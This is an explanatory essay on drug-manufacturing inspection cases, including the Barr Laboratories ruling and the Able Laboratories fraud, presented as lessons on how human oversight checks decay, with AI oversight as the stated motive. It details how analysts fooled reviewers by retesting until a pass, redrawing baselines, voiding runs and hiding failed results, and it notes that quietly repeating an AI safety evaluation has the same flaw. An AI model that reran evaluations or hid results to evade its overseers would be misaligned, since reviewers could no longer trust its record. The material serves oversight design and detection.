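# What pharmaceutical inspection findings reveal about how human oversight controls decay

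## How drug makers check their own work and how inspectors check them

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally binding rules on how companies make, test and document medicines. Americans often call it CGMP, with a C for "current". Patients cannot tell by looking whether a tablet contains the right amount of the right drug, and manufacturers can test only a small share of what they make because testing destroys the tablets. GMP therefore also relies on records and people who check them. One employee reviews another's test results, a separate department approves the procedures, and someone signs off on each batch before it goes on sale. Government inspectors, who in the United States work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), visit factories to see whether these checks are done properly.

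For more than thirty years inspectors have published cases in which the checking carried on and had stopped working. Control decay is the state in which people still perform and sign a check that no longer catches what it exists to catch. One route to it is neglect: a reviewer with forty records on the desk reads three and signs them all. The other is evasion, as when an analyst deletes a failing result before the reviewer opens the file, so that even a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong. Either way the factory ends up with a complete form and a genuine signature, and an inspector who looks only at the form will learn nothing. (The published cases are, of course, only the ones that somebody caught.)

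People who design human oversight of AI systems have a practical reason to study these cases. Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person, as the last step, to review a system's output or approve its next action. These arrangements are too new to have a long history of failures, whereas drug factories have decades of signed human checks that failed.

### From the sample to the signature

Most of the American rules date from 1978. Their current text is *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The easiest way to understand them is to follow one batch. Suppose a company presses a million blood-pressure tablets.

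During production, workers fill in a batch record, which starts as a copy of a master document that one person has signed and a second has independently checked. Workers also check each other as they make the drug. When one worker weighs out an ingredient, another confirms the weight and the container, and when one adds it to the mixer, another verifies that step. A company may let automated equipment do the work of one of the two, provided that a person checks that the equipment did it properly. The finished record names who performed and who checked each significant step.

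Then someone takes samples, following a written plan that sets the method and the number of tablets. In the laboratory, an analyst measures at least the identity and strength of the active ingredient and compares the results with the specification, the limits the product must meet. The analyst must keep, initial and date all the records, including weights, calculations and every graph from the instrument. A second person reviews the original records "for accuracy, completeness, and compliance with established standards" (eCFR) and initials them to show that this was done. This is called second-person review, and much of the trouble in later cases starts at this step.

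The file now goes to the quality unit, a department independent of production that must approve procedures and release or reject each batch. Its staff must review all the production and laboratory records before any of the million tablets leaves. If they are satisfied, an authorised person signs the release. Even an email approving the release counts as an official record, open to inspectors, according to FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of questions and answers for manufacturers.

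When a test result falls outside the limits, called an out-of-specification result, the company must investigate it thoroughly, even if the batch has already shipped. It must also check other batches that the same fault may have affected. If the tablets are defective, the company must reject them, though it may rework the material and test it again. If the test was at fault, for example because an analyst misread a flask or diluted a solution twice, FDA lets the company set the result aside, but only with a documented scientific justification. The discarded result stays in the file that the quality unit sees.

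The people who check the analyst's work do not need to handle the tablets. The second person reads the analyst's records, and the quality unit reads what both of them have signed. If the analyst leaves out a result, every later check is likely to miss it too. The tablets can still be tested later, because the company must keep a reserve sample large enough to run nearly all the required tests twice. For most products, it must keep the sample until a year after the expiry date. But routine release does not require anyone to test it.

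### Where judgement enters a laboratory test

It might seem that an instrument leaves little room for interpretation. The commonest technique in these cases, high-performance liquid chromatography, leaves a good deal.

The analyst dissolves some tablets and puts a vial of the solution into the instrument. The instrument injects a small measured volume into a stream of liquid, which a pump pushes through a narrow column packed with fine particles. The drug and its impurities cling to the particles to different degrees, so they come out at different times. A detector at the exit draws a line that runs roughly flat while only liquid passes, then rises and falls as each substance comes through. Each rise and fall is a peak, and its area is proportional to the amount of the substance. To turn area into dose, the analyst also injects a standard, a solution of known strength. If both solutions should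 have the same concentration, the sum is simple:

strength (% of the labelled dose) = 100 × peak area of the sample ÷ peak area of the standard

Somebody or something has to decide where a peak begins and ends, because real signals drift and neighbouring peaks overlap. Chemists call this step integration: drawing a baseline under the peak and computing the area above it. The chromatography data system, the software that runs the instrument and stores the results, normally does this from preset values. An analyst can change those values, or draw the baseline by hand, and calculate the result again from the stored signal. That is reprocessing. (The regulations also use the word for reworking a batch of actual tablets, which is a different thing.)

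A small change to the baseline can turn a failing result into a passing one. Suppose the limits are 95 to 105 percent, the standard gives an area of 1,000 units and the sample gives 946. The tablets fail at 94.6 percent. If the analyst lowers the baseline a little, the area grows to 952 and the same tablets pass at 95.2 percent. For an impurity, where the company wants a small number, the analyst would raise the baseline instead.

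Analysts sometimes have legitimate reasons to redraw a baseline, because software does misplace them. FDA accepts reprocessing if the laboratory follows written procedures and keeps each result for review, but adds that most analyses should not regularly need it. A reviewer who has only a printout cannot easily judge whether the redrawing was justified, because the printout shows one version of the baseline and not how many others the analyst tried. FDA therefore does not accept a printout in place of an electronic file that a user can still reprocess.

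### What makes a record worth reviewing

Reviewers need to know how a number was produced as well as what it is. They learn this partly from metadata, the contextual information needed to understand a value. FDA gives the example of "23", which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Metadata also includes the time of the test, the instrument and the analyst's identity. Reviewers also need the audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log in which the computer records who created, changed or deleted a record. For a chromatography run, it should include the user's name, the date and time, the integration settings and the details of any reprocessing. FDA compares reading an audit trail to looking at the crossings-out on a paper record, and expects whoever reviews a record to review the changes to its data too.

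Data integrity means that records are complete, consistent and accurate. Inspectors and companies break it down into five criteria with the acronym ALCOA. It has no legal definition, as AFDO's *Data Integrity and the FDA* (2018), a set of slides from a conference of food and drug officials, points out. The guidance that contains it is not binding, but FDA ties each of the five letters to specific binding regulations. Some of the examples below come from a warning letter that the slides reproduce; the others are invented.

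| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person who did the work | Five analysts use one login, and nobody can tell which of them changed a result |
| Legible | Other people can read it | A handwritten 9 could be a 4 |
| Contemporaneous | The person records the work while doing it | An analyst had entered completion times for tests that were still running (AFDO) |
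| Original | It is the first record, or a true copy of it | Someone at the same laboratory had put sample weights on blank pieces of paper instead of the test data sheets (AFDO) |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | The balance shows 20.1 mg and the notebook has 21.0 mg |

Illegibility is the only breach that is obvious from the page. An inspector had to be in the room checking the time to catch the analyst whose completion times were impossible.

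### How an inspection runs

The FDA inspects for four purposes, according to *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification* by Rogers, a senior official at the agency. It makes periodic surveillance visits, follows up on earlier violations, investigates specific problems such as complaints and recalls, and checks a factory before approving a new product. The investigator shows credentials, hands over a notice of inspection, and then goes through the operation, questioning employees and collecting records.

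Advance notice of an inspection affects what the investigator is likely to see. More than half of the manufacturers supplying the American market are overseas, and FDA generally announced its foreign inspections in advance, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. FDA investigators abroad also often relied on translators provided by the inspected company. FDA has since moved towards unannounced inspections. According to Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, the unannounced share of inspections rose from 47 percent in fiscal 2025 to 87 percent in the part of fiscal 2026 they cover for FDA's India office, and from 19 to 61 percent for its China office.

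At the end of an inspection, the investigator meets the factory's managers. If conditions appear to be violations, the investigator gives them a Form 483, which lists the observations, and goes through each one with them. FDA explains, in its answers to common questions about the form, that it is not a final finding that anyone broke the law. The form also omits matters whose significance the investigator could not yet judge, so a short one is weak evidence of a well-run factory. Companies do not have to reply, but FDA (2026), in draft guidance on these replies, recommends doing so within 15 business days and warns that it will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a reply that arrives later.

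The investigator then writes a longer report, and the agency places the inspection in one of three classes, which FDA (2024) defines in a one-page summary:

- No action indicated: the investigator found nothing objectionable, though there may have been points to discuss.
- Voluntary action indicated: there were objectionable conditions, and the agency leaves the company to correct them.
- Official action indicated: the company is out of compliance and must act.

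Under an operating model in force since October 21, 2026, the inspectors' own office closes routine surveillance cases within 90 days if they need no action. Cases in the other two classes go to FDA's drug centre for a final decision, according to FDA Law Blog, which is published by a Washington law firm. No classification is permanent. The agency calls an inspection a "snapshot in time", and a factory that passes one can let its controls weaken the following month.

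If the violations are significant, FDA may send a warning letter that describes them and demands correction. It can go further by stopping a factory's products at the border with an import alert, or by going to court.

Other countries have similar systems. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects in Britain and national authorities inspect in the European Union, while the World Health Organization and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of inspectorates, publish international guidance. Regulators also rely on each other's inspections. In fiscal 2025, FDA recognised 392 routine inspections by European Union and British authorities, according to FDA Law Blog's count.

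### What the public can read

Warning letters are the easiest documents to find. FDA's *Warning Letters* page lists them by company and date, with the company's response and the agency's closing letter where these exist. FDA cautions that the matters described in a letter may have changed since then. It also removes confidential information from some letters, often replacing a product or process with "(b)(4)". This mark refers to the trade secrets exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records.

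FDA publishes Form 483s less consistently. It posts some at its own discretion and others because many people have asked for them, according to the industry guide *Free Access to FDA 483s*. To see the rest, a reader has to file a request and wait. Ulrich and Lurie (2025) found in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* that the agency finished only 30.1 percent of complex requests within the 20-working-day limit in fiscal 2024 and ended the year with 3,967 requests and appeals outstanding.

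FDA also publishes inspection figures, but they are incomplete. Its *Inspection Classification Database* gives final outcomes by company but omits inspections that still await enforcement action, which probably include some of the worst. The counts of Form 483 observations in *Inspection Observations* exclude forms that investigators prepared by hand.

The most contested redaction is the name of the drug. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in October 2025 that FDA had for decades blacked out the names of generic drugs in inspection reports on foreign factories. The agency argues that the law on commercial confidentiality requires this. Janet Woodcock, who led its drug safety work for many years, told the reporters that the reports typically contain no manufacturing secrets. A former FDA manager said the agency would have had to cut more of what inspectors saw if it had left the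 names in. That tradeoff is bad for patients who want to know about their own medicine, but it helps someone studying how a check failed, because most of the description of what people did, signed or deleted remains.

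## Repeating tests until a batch passes: the Barr Laboratories ruling of 1993

The 1978 rules required a company to investigate a failed test result, but did not specify how many times an analyst could repeat the test or what should happen to the first result if the next one passed. In the early 1990s FDA fought over both questions in court with Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker with factories in Northvale, New Jersey, and Pomona, New York. The agency still cites the court's 1993 ruling.

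### What inspectors found at Barr

FDA investigators inspected Barr's Northvale factory in 1989 and cited the company for not investigating failures or explaining its retests. They inspected the Northvale and Pomona factories in 1991 and again in February 1992, when they listed 75 criticisms of Northvale and 47 of Pomona, many of which Barr had heard before. Barr sued the agency that April over what it saw as ad hoc regulation, and the government sued Barr in June for an injunction. Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey heard both sides for much of that autumn. In his opinion in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, he compared them to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner."

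Wolin found that until recently Barr had rarely investigated failed results properly. At best, it had looked into some failures without keeping a record. According to Barr's own testimony, its microbiology laboratory used to discard a failing first result without evaluating it.

By the time of the hearing, Barr had a written procedure for failed chemical tests. The laboratory looked for an error, and if it found none, two more analysts each retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average also passed. For example, Barr would release a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 percent against a lower limit of 90, because the average was 90.3. If the average failed, Barr took new samples from the batch. An employee with no scientific training gave the final approval on investigations, and Wolin wrote that he had "little confidence"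 in this arrangement.

### One bad result or one bad batch

The government argued that a batch failed whenever any single result fell outside the limits, unless the company could show that the result was invalid. One of its witnesses applied this even to one bad tablet in a million. Barr replied that a batch failed only when further testing confirmed the first result.

Barr was right that a failing result can come from a laboratory error. Analysts misread instruments, miscalculate and use the wrong standard solution for comparison. An expert in pharmaceutical biology testified that some influences on a test are too subtle for an investigation to find. But a company that is allowed to retest whenever it dislikes a result can get almost any batch to pass, as simple arithmetic shows.

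Suppose a batch truly contains 89.0 percent of the labelled amount of a drug and the lower limit is 90.0 percent, so the manufacturer should not sell it. Suppose also that the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, so about two thirds of repeated measurements fall within one point of the true value. A single test would then give a result of 90.0 percent or higher, and pass the batch, about 16 percent of the time.

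If the analyst tests the same material five times, all five tests fail with probability 0.841⁵, or about 42 percent, so at least one passes about 58 percent of the time. If the laboratory instead averages the five results, the random errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1.0 ÷ √5, or about 0.45, which puts the limit more than two standard deviations above the true value. The average therefore passes only about 1.3 percent of the time.

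| Number of tests on the 89.0 percent batch | Chance that at least one passes | Chance that the average of all of them passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 0.08% |

The extra tests are the same in both columns. More testing protects patients if the laboratory uses all the results, but if it keeps only the best one, each extra test gives a bad batch another chance to pass.

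Consider the reviewer, who has a record in front of them that shows one pass. A good batch, at say 95 percent, would pass practically every time. If the analyst ran a single test, a pass is therefore about six times as likely from the good batch as from the bad one. If the analyst ran five tests and kept the best, it is only 1.7 times as likely. If the analyst meant to carry on until something passed, both batches were always going to pass and the record is worthless as evidence. The reviewer cannot tell these situations apart unless the record gives the number of attempts, and every result along with it. (The same goes for any noisy test that someone can quietly repeat, such as a safety evaluation of an AI model.)

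The arithmetic also counts against the government's position. A batch that truly contains 91.0 percent is fit for sale, yet a single test would fail it about 16 percent of the time. If any failed test meant rejecting the batch, a company that tested this one five times would reject it 58 percent of the time, so the safest policy for a manufacturer would be to test as little as the law allowed.

### What the judge decided

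Wolin rejected the government's definition of failure and most of Barr's practice. He ruled that whether a retest is justified depends on what an investigation finds, and that the investigation must start before any retesting. The analyst must report the result to a supervisor. They then check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and write down each step.

If investigators find that the analyst made a mistake, a limited retest replaces the bad result. If they find that a worker left out an ingredient or that the mixing time was wrong, the first result was true and retesting cannot fix the batch. Often they find no cause. Wolin accepted this and allowed more extensive retesting to learn whether the first result was a fluke, but the company's procedure had to fix in advance the point at which testing would stop. If the results were unsatisfactory at that point, the company had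 to reject the batch.

The judge declined to say how many retests were enough, because that depended on the product's history and the type of test. He came closest to giving a number in a footnote based on an FDA inspector's testimony, where he wrote that three passes out of four or five out of six would not overcome a failure, but seven out of eight possibly would.

Wolin rejected Barr's fixed rule of two passes out of three, but his reasoning was weaker than his conclusion. In ordering the recall of one painkiller batch, he wrote that he was not satisfied with a 66 percent chance that the passing results were right. But two passes in three tests do not mean there is a 66 percent chance that the batch is good. For the 89.0 percent batch above, two retests would both pass only about 2.5 percent of the time, so a strict limit of two was far from the worst rule Barr could have had. Expert witnesses,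 including Barr's own statistician, made the better objection that a company had to consider all the data. An 89 followed by two 91s is weak evidence that the true value is above 90, and under Barr's procedure a failed average led to a new round of sampling.

An article in BioPharm International blames the ruling's "peculiar judicial conclusions" and FDA's response to them for turning a minor laboratory problem into a major one. But it also describes repeatedly testing a batch and accepting it on one passing result as the most significant abuse of statistics in the field.

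Wolin was stricter about three other ways of getting rid of a failure:

- **Resampling.** A retest uses the material already in the laboratory, while a resample is fresh material from the batch. Wolin allowed resampling where the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, provides for it, or where there is evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative. One example from the hearing was of staff who took the first fifty tablets off the machine instead of collecting them throughout the run. Suspicion was not enough.
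- **Averaging.** An average can hide a failing result among passing ones. It is worst in tests of content uniformity, which measure how much the dose varies from tablet to tablet, because the variation is what the test is for.
- **Discarding outliers.** An outlier test is a statistical rule for spotting a result too far from the others to belong with them. The pharmacopeia allowed companies to use it to reject results from biological tests, which vary a great deal, and did not mention chemical ones. Wolin took the omission as a prohibition.

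The government had asked for a recall of fifteen batches, and the judge ordered a recall of twelve. Barr had released eight of the twelve because new samples passed. In another of the twelve, a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets tested contained only 64.8 percent of the intended codeine. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and sold the batch. Those passes did not establish that the failing result was an error, and Barr had no reason to think that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

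One of the three batches he spared was of propylthiouracil tablets. Barr had blamed the analyst for that batch's failed test too, but this time it had documented the suspected errors and repeated the test with the correct standards.

Wolin refused to shut the company down because it had greatly improved under threat of the lawsuit. He stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until it had shown that its manufacturing processes worked, and let it keep selling 15 others if it retested existing batches by his rules. Barr could not defend its retesting procedure on the grounds that other companies used it too.

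### From the ruling to FDA's guidance

Within months of the ruling, FDA managers summarised it for their district offices and wrote parts of it into the inspectors' manual, the *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), according to a trade report of the time, the Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Guidance for companies took much longer. McDowall (2025), in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, dates the draft to 1996, though FDA's docket number for it begins with 1998. The agency did not finish it until October 2006, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006). By then, inspectors had found that Able Laboratories, a New Jersey company that collapsed in 2005, had no documented limit on retests.

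The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). FDA said the revision mostly updated terms and clarified the advice on outliers and averages. Manufacturers are legally required to investigate these results, although the guidance itself is not binding. FDA divides the investigation into two phases.

Phase I takes place in the laboratory, if possible before anyone throws away the solutions. The supervisor discusses the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, checks the calculations and confirms the instrument was working. To test a theory about what went wrong, they can inject the same solution again if they suspect a brief instrument malfunction, or extract the drug further if they suspect it had not fully dissolved out of the tablet. These repeat measurements help to find a cause but do not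 replace the failed result on their own.

If Phase I finds no clear laboratory error, the quality unit leads a Phase II investigation of the whole manufacturing process. In Phase II, the laboratory may also retest, preferably with a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. A written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and nobody should change that number based on the results.

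FDA allows a company to invalidate a result only if someone has observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain it. A spilled solution would qualify. A passing retest does not, because it shows only that the two results differ. The investigation can therefore end in three ways:

| What the investigation finds | What happens to the failed result | What happens to the batch |
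|---|---|---|
| A documented laboratory error | The retest replaces it, but the original stays on file | The quality unit judges it on the valid results |
| A real fault in the batch | It stands | The company rejects the batch and checks others that may share the fault |
| No cause, and no confirmation of the failure | It counts in the decision along with all the retests | The quality unit may still release it, but should err on the side of caution |

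The case in the last row is the easiest to abuse, so FDA works through an example. The limits are 90.0 to 110.0 percent, and the first result is 89.5. Seven retests all come out between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, the production records show no problems, the product has a good history, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably conclude that the 89.5 did not reflect the batch. The count matches the judge's seven out of eight, but how closely the retests agree matters as much as how many passed. An 89.0 percent batch like the one above would pass seven retests planned in advance only about once in 400,000 attempts, but it would eventually collect seven passes if the company kept testing until it had them.

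FDA accepts an average if the method already calls for one and limits how far the individual results may vary. It objects to averaging a failure with the retests that the failure prompted, even though averaging five results was much stricter than keeping the best of them in the earlier arithmetic. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do 80, 85 and 105. Both averages pass, but the first set tends to confirm that the batch is weak, and the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable.

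A July 2025 warning letter to Exela Pharma Sciences shows that the practice persists (FDA, 2025). Sterility tests for injectable drugs rely on a nutrient medium in which any microbes will grow, so a laboratory first has to check that the medium supports growth. If it does not, contaminated drugs can look sterile. One lot of Exela's medium failed this check twice and passed on the third attempt. The company then used that lot in releasing drugs, including fentanyl and sodium bicarbonate injections. Its investigation concluded that no product was affected, because the retest had passed.

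Blaming failures on "laboratory error" can also become a habit. From 2024 onwards, a contract laboratory kept attributing failed sterility tests to technician error without fixing the cause. FDA (2025) told it in August to have an independent reviewer examine every failed result it had invalidated in the previous three years. That is a sensible remedy because, while one technician's mistake is plausible, a long run of them means that either the laboratory makes too many errors for anyone to trust its passes or some of the failures were real.

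### Voiding the whole run

Once companies had to justify each discarded result, analysts who wanted a second attempt had a reason to discard a larger set of data instead. In a chromatography run, some injections are of the standard solution. These make up the system suitability test, which checks that the instrument is working. If the test shows a fault, FDA advises the laboratory not to use any data from the suspect period. This advice is sound, because a faulty instrument's passing results are no more reliable than its failing ones.

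But an analyst who has already seen the tablets fail can make the suitability test fail too. McDowall (2024), in *Ingenious Ways to Manipulate Peak Integration?*, describes how the analyst redraws the baselines under the standard's peaks until the areas no longer meet the criteria. If repeated injections of the standard must agree within 2 percent and all have areas close to 1,000 units, redrawing one baseline to give an area of 960 is enough to void the run. The tablets' failing result then never counts as out of specification, nobody opens an investigation, and the analyst starts again. Causing a real fault, such as a leaking pump, can have the same effect.

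In this calculation, replacing a run because of a real malfunction doesn't raise a bad batch's chance of passing, because malfunctions affect good and bad results alike and the replacement counts as a first attempt. Voiding a run after seeing its result adds a hidden attempt, and five attempts give the 89.0 percent batch a 58 percent chance of passing.

One company's written procedure openly let analysts abort a run if it seemed to be failing, according to an FDA observation quoted in *What do you do with Orphan Data Created during Data Acquisition?* by Waters, which makes chromatography systems. The quality control manager confirmed that analysts stopped runs they expected to invalidate later. Laboratories can also manipulate the suitability test itself. According to a warning letter excerpted by Ofni Systems, a software company, an analyst admitted that the laboratory ran more standard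 injections than it needed and deleted any bad ones so that the instrument would pass.

Inspectors and reviewers look for invented malfunctions by checking for the traces that real ones leave. A leaking pump seal distorts the peaks and makes substances come out late, so McDowall advises looking for both signs in the voided run. The instrument's logbook should show who reported the fault, who repaired it and how they confirmed that the instrument was fit for use, and the times of these entries should match those on the data files. The reviewer should also compare the baselines under the standards with those under the samples, because the laboratory has to process every injection in a run in the same way. If someone has reworked only the standards, the reviewer should ask why.

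Searching the database for short and aborted runs can reveal a pattern that no single file would show. FDA expects the audit trail to capture every aborted injection and the company to investigate and justify it. McDowall recounts that inspectors at one site of Aurobindo, an Indian drug maker, counted 6,337 error messages dated between July 1 and August 1, 2022 in the chromatography system's message centre. They included 411 instrument failures and 13 runs stopped by an error or by the user. Such messages do not prove that anyone cheated, since neglected equipment would produce them too, but they give an inspector a list of runs to open. The voided runs should still contain the tablets' results. If instruments seem to break down mainly when a batch is failing, faulty equipment is probably not the cause.

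## Reviewers who read the printout and not the electronic record: Able Laboratories, 2005

At Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, the company's reviewers and visiting FDA inspectors read printouts and notebooks instead of searching the chromatography database for suspicious runs. Failing results sat in the database for years. After investigators looked there in May 2005, Able stopped production within three weeks and recalled all its drugs.

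Able had revenues of $103.2 million in 2004, according to Able Laboratories' *Original Disclosure Statement Pursuant to Section 1125 of the Bankruptcy Code* (2006). Before selling a new generic, it had to send FDA test data showing that its version matched the original, and FDA could inspect the factory before approving the drug. McDowall writes that Able passed several of these pre-approval inspections because the inspectors concentrated on paper records, which looked adequate. Inspectors had many chances to look further. A commercial database entry, Redica's *Able Laboratories Inc. [South Plainfield / United States of America]*, lists 13 known inspections of the site up to June 2005. One of them led to a Form 483 ten weeks before the inspection that exposed the fraud.

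McDowall says a whistleblower prompted that inspection. Able Laboratories told its creditors that it had found problems with its product development data and voluntarily reported them to FDA. Both could be true, but Able announced the findings of its internal review on May 23, three weeks after the investigators arrived, and it had good reason to look cooperative. The routine reviews did not uncover the problem in either account.

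### What the investigators found in the software

Four investigators spent 29 days on the inspection between May 2 and July 1. According to McDowall, the audit trail in Able's chromatography software had been running since installation, and nobody could switch it off. The investigators could therefore follow the changes that the notebooks left out.

In the Form 483 that FDA (2005) gave the company, the investigators made 12 observations. One of them lists 22 batches as examples, with the original failing result beside the passing one that Able reported. These are some of the worst:

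| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, a heart drug: amount dissolved from one tablet | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin, for chest pain: strength | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories, for nausea: highest unknown impurity | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Propoxyphene with acetaminophen, a painkiller: propoxyphene in one sample of the mixed powder | 238.5% | 103.2% |

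In the atenolol test, an analyst puts a tablet in a stirred liquid and measures how much of the drug has dissolved after a set time. McDowall gives the lower limit as 90 percent. FDA blacked out most of the limits in the published form, but another observation shows this one as 85 percent. The tablet that measured 30.9 percent failed badly by either figure. Two tablets from another atenolol batch failed much more narrowly, at 83.7 and 83.8 percent, and Able reported 98.9 and 98.7.

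The figure of 3,184 recalled batches also comes from the Form 483. FDA published the recalls product by product, so the total is hard to check against its notices. The notices confirm, however, that the recall covered whole product lines. In the weekly enforcement report for July 6, FDA (2005) listed 68 lots of atenolol and 149 of hydrocodone with acetaminophen, among others. The stated reason was a "lack of assurance" that Able had followed its own procedures when testing the drugs.

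Able also used its edited results to get rid of a check. Manufacturers test samples of powder from different parts of the mixer, because badly mixed powder makes some tablets too strong and others too weak. In March 2004 Able asked FDA for permission to stop this testing for its propoxyphene painkiller. It sent only passing results, leaving out failures in the powder or finished tablets of 12 batches. FDA agreed that September.

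### How a signed review missed it

For two propoxyphene painkiller tablets, staff at Able had cut and pasted the headers on the chromatograms, the printed graphs from the instrument, so that the injections appeared to be in sequence. Reviewers might well check the sequence, since a gap could mean that someone had left out a result, but they would have found nothing wrong in the printouts they received.

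Other changes were invisible on paper because the printed numbers did come from the software. The strength calculation depends on the weight of the sample, so entering a lower weight makes the drug look stronger. In one batch, an analyst kept changing the weight until the result rose from 89.9 percent to a passing 95.9 percent. For a 100 mg sample, entering 93.7 mg would produce that increase. The notebook did not contain the original weight, so the reviewer had nothing to compare the entered weight with.

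An analyst testing a batch of codeine tablets changed the processing method (the settings the software uses to find and measure peaks) until the result passed. The reported variation in dose between tablets fell from 8.3 to 5.5 percent. Staff also substituted vials. The second vial gives a genuine chromatogram, so a reviewer cannot tell from the printout that there was a first one.

The passing results went into the reports used to release batches, and some went into annual reports to FDA, so later readers did not see the failures either.

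The investigators found that Able's quality unit released batches without reviewing the electronic data or the audit trails. Nobody checked the injections, processing methods or sample weights behind the reported results, and nobody audited the chromatography system. A review is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would sign whatever the analyst had done. Even a conscientious review of the paper file came close to that, because the file contained so little that could have changed the decision.

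It is less clear whether the quality staff could have understood the electronic records if they had opened them. McDowall says that quality staff in many organisations have minimal expertise in reviewing such records and are content with signed paper. Reading a chromatography file takes some knowledge of how integration works and which settings an analyst might have reason to change. The investigators did document poor training in the laboratory, where analysts were not routinely taught the company's procedures for failed results.

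But reviewers' ignorance does not explain all of it, because the investigators found supervisors as well as analysts replacing failed results. Second-person review relies on the second person's independence. One supervisor, Dilip Patel, was responsible for ensuring that chemists followed the rules on investigating and recording failures. In *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, US Department of Justice prosecutors alleged that he directed a chemist to falsify a dissolution test in late 2004, on instructions from Shashikant Shah. Shah was the vice president responsible for dealings with regulators and for both quality control, which produced the results, and quality assurance, which checked them.

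McDowall, writing twenty years later, sums up senior management's approach in his own words as "each batch will pass—or you're fired". There is also earlier evidence of pressure from the top. *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (The Pink Sheet, 2007) quotes plea agreements in which former employees described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company". The charges against Patel list the aims as winning FDA approvals and increasing sales and profit, and do not mention threats of dismissal. A more careful reviewer could have caught some of the altered results, but would have had to report them to people who already knew.

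Able's staff did not always follow its written retesting procedure, which an auditor who read nothing else would have approved. The procedure, in force from August 2003, required staff to fix the number of retests in advance, much as the judge in the Barr case had demanded, and to involve a second chemist. The investigators found that staff had followed neither rule when retesting one lot of methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder.

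The paper records also held clues for anyone who compared them. Able was supposed to issue notebooks in numerical order and log them, but the log had large unexplained gaps. A 2001 batch record for a hydrocodone product was printed with the wrong range for tablet thickness, which someone had corrected by hand. The measurements in the batch record fitted the corrected range, but a separate data sheet from the development department gave thicknesses for 60 tablets that fitted the misprinted one. Measurements of stored tablets in June 2005 agreed with the corrected range, so whoever filled in the data sheet had probably made up the numbers to fit the misprinted range.

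### The end of the company and the prosecutions

Able filed for bankruptcy on July 18, 2005. It asked FDA to let it recheck the data behind its approved products, have an outside consultant verify the work, and relaunch the products without a full review. FDA refused and told the company to submit new applications with new data. Able's managers thought this could take up to 18 months per drug, which the company could not survive. FDA withdrew ten approvals that August at Able's request, according to the Federal Register's *Able Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Ten Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (2005). Sun Pharmaceutical bought most of what was left for $23.1 million, less than a third of the value of the drugs that customers had returned by the following February.

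By August 2007 six quality control employees had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jose Concepcion*, Concepcion admitted that in December 2001, when he was a group leader, he falsified stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its quality in storage. Shah also pleaded guilty. FDA's debarment order, *Shashikant Shah* (2012), dates the conspiracy from about 1999 to May 2005 and bars him from working for drug applicants for five years. McDowall reports that Shah went to prison for 18 months, while the other staff whose sentences McDowall describes received probation and fines. The US securities regulator had sued Shah for insider trading in 2007, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA debars four QC officials over Able Labs recall scandal* (2012).

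### From the printout to the audit trail

FDA could already require companies to read their electronic records under existing law. The 1978 rules do not mention audit trails, but they required a second person to review the original records for completeness. McDowall describes the Able inspection as the first in which FDA cited a company for not reviewing audit trails. Since then, the agency has interpreted the 1978 requirement to include the electronic record and the relevant audit trail entries. FDA also added a data integrity audit to its programme for pre-approval inspections.

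Under FDA's 2018 guidance, the people who review a record, including the quality unit, should also review its audit trail. The rules allow a direct supervisor to check some activities. Able shows why this is dangerous, because its supervisors were among the people changing results.

How often somebody must read the log depends on the kind of record:

- If the rules already say when to review the data, the same timing applies to the audit trail. Some production records need review after each significant step, and the data for a batch need review before its release.
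- If the rules do not set a time, the company decides from an assessment of the risk. It should consider how critical the data are, what other controls protect them and how an error could affect the product.

FDA gives logs of instrument status, communications between instruments, and alerts as examples suited to the second approach. These logs rarely show anyone changing a result, but they could matter a great deal in an investigation of suspicious breakdowns.

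FDA still accepts paper when it is the original record, as it can be for a balance or a pH meter that prints its reading. It does not accept a printout alone from an infrared instrument, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. If the printout does not show the full spectrum, it may leave out the part that would reveal a contaminant.

According to McDowall, international inspectors also expect companies to review the electronic records in a chromatography system instead of the printouts. He cites sections 9.6 and 9.8 of PI 041, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme's 2021 guidance on data management and integrity in drug factories and distribution. He asks whether quality assurance departments have the skills to review these records. Draft European rules on documentation and computer systems, published for consultation in July 2025, are more detailed, and he expects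 them to be onerous.

### Can reading the log become a ritual too?

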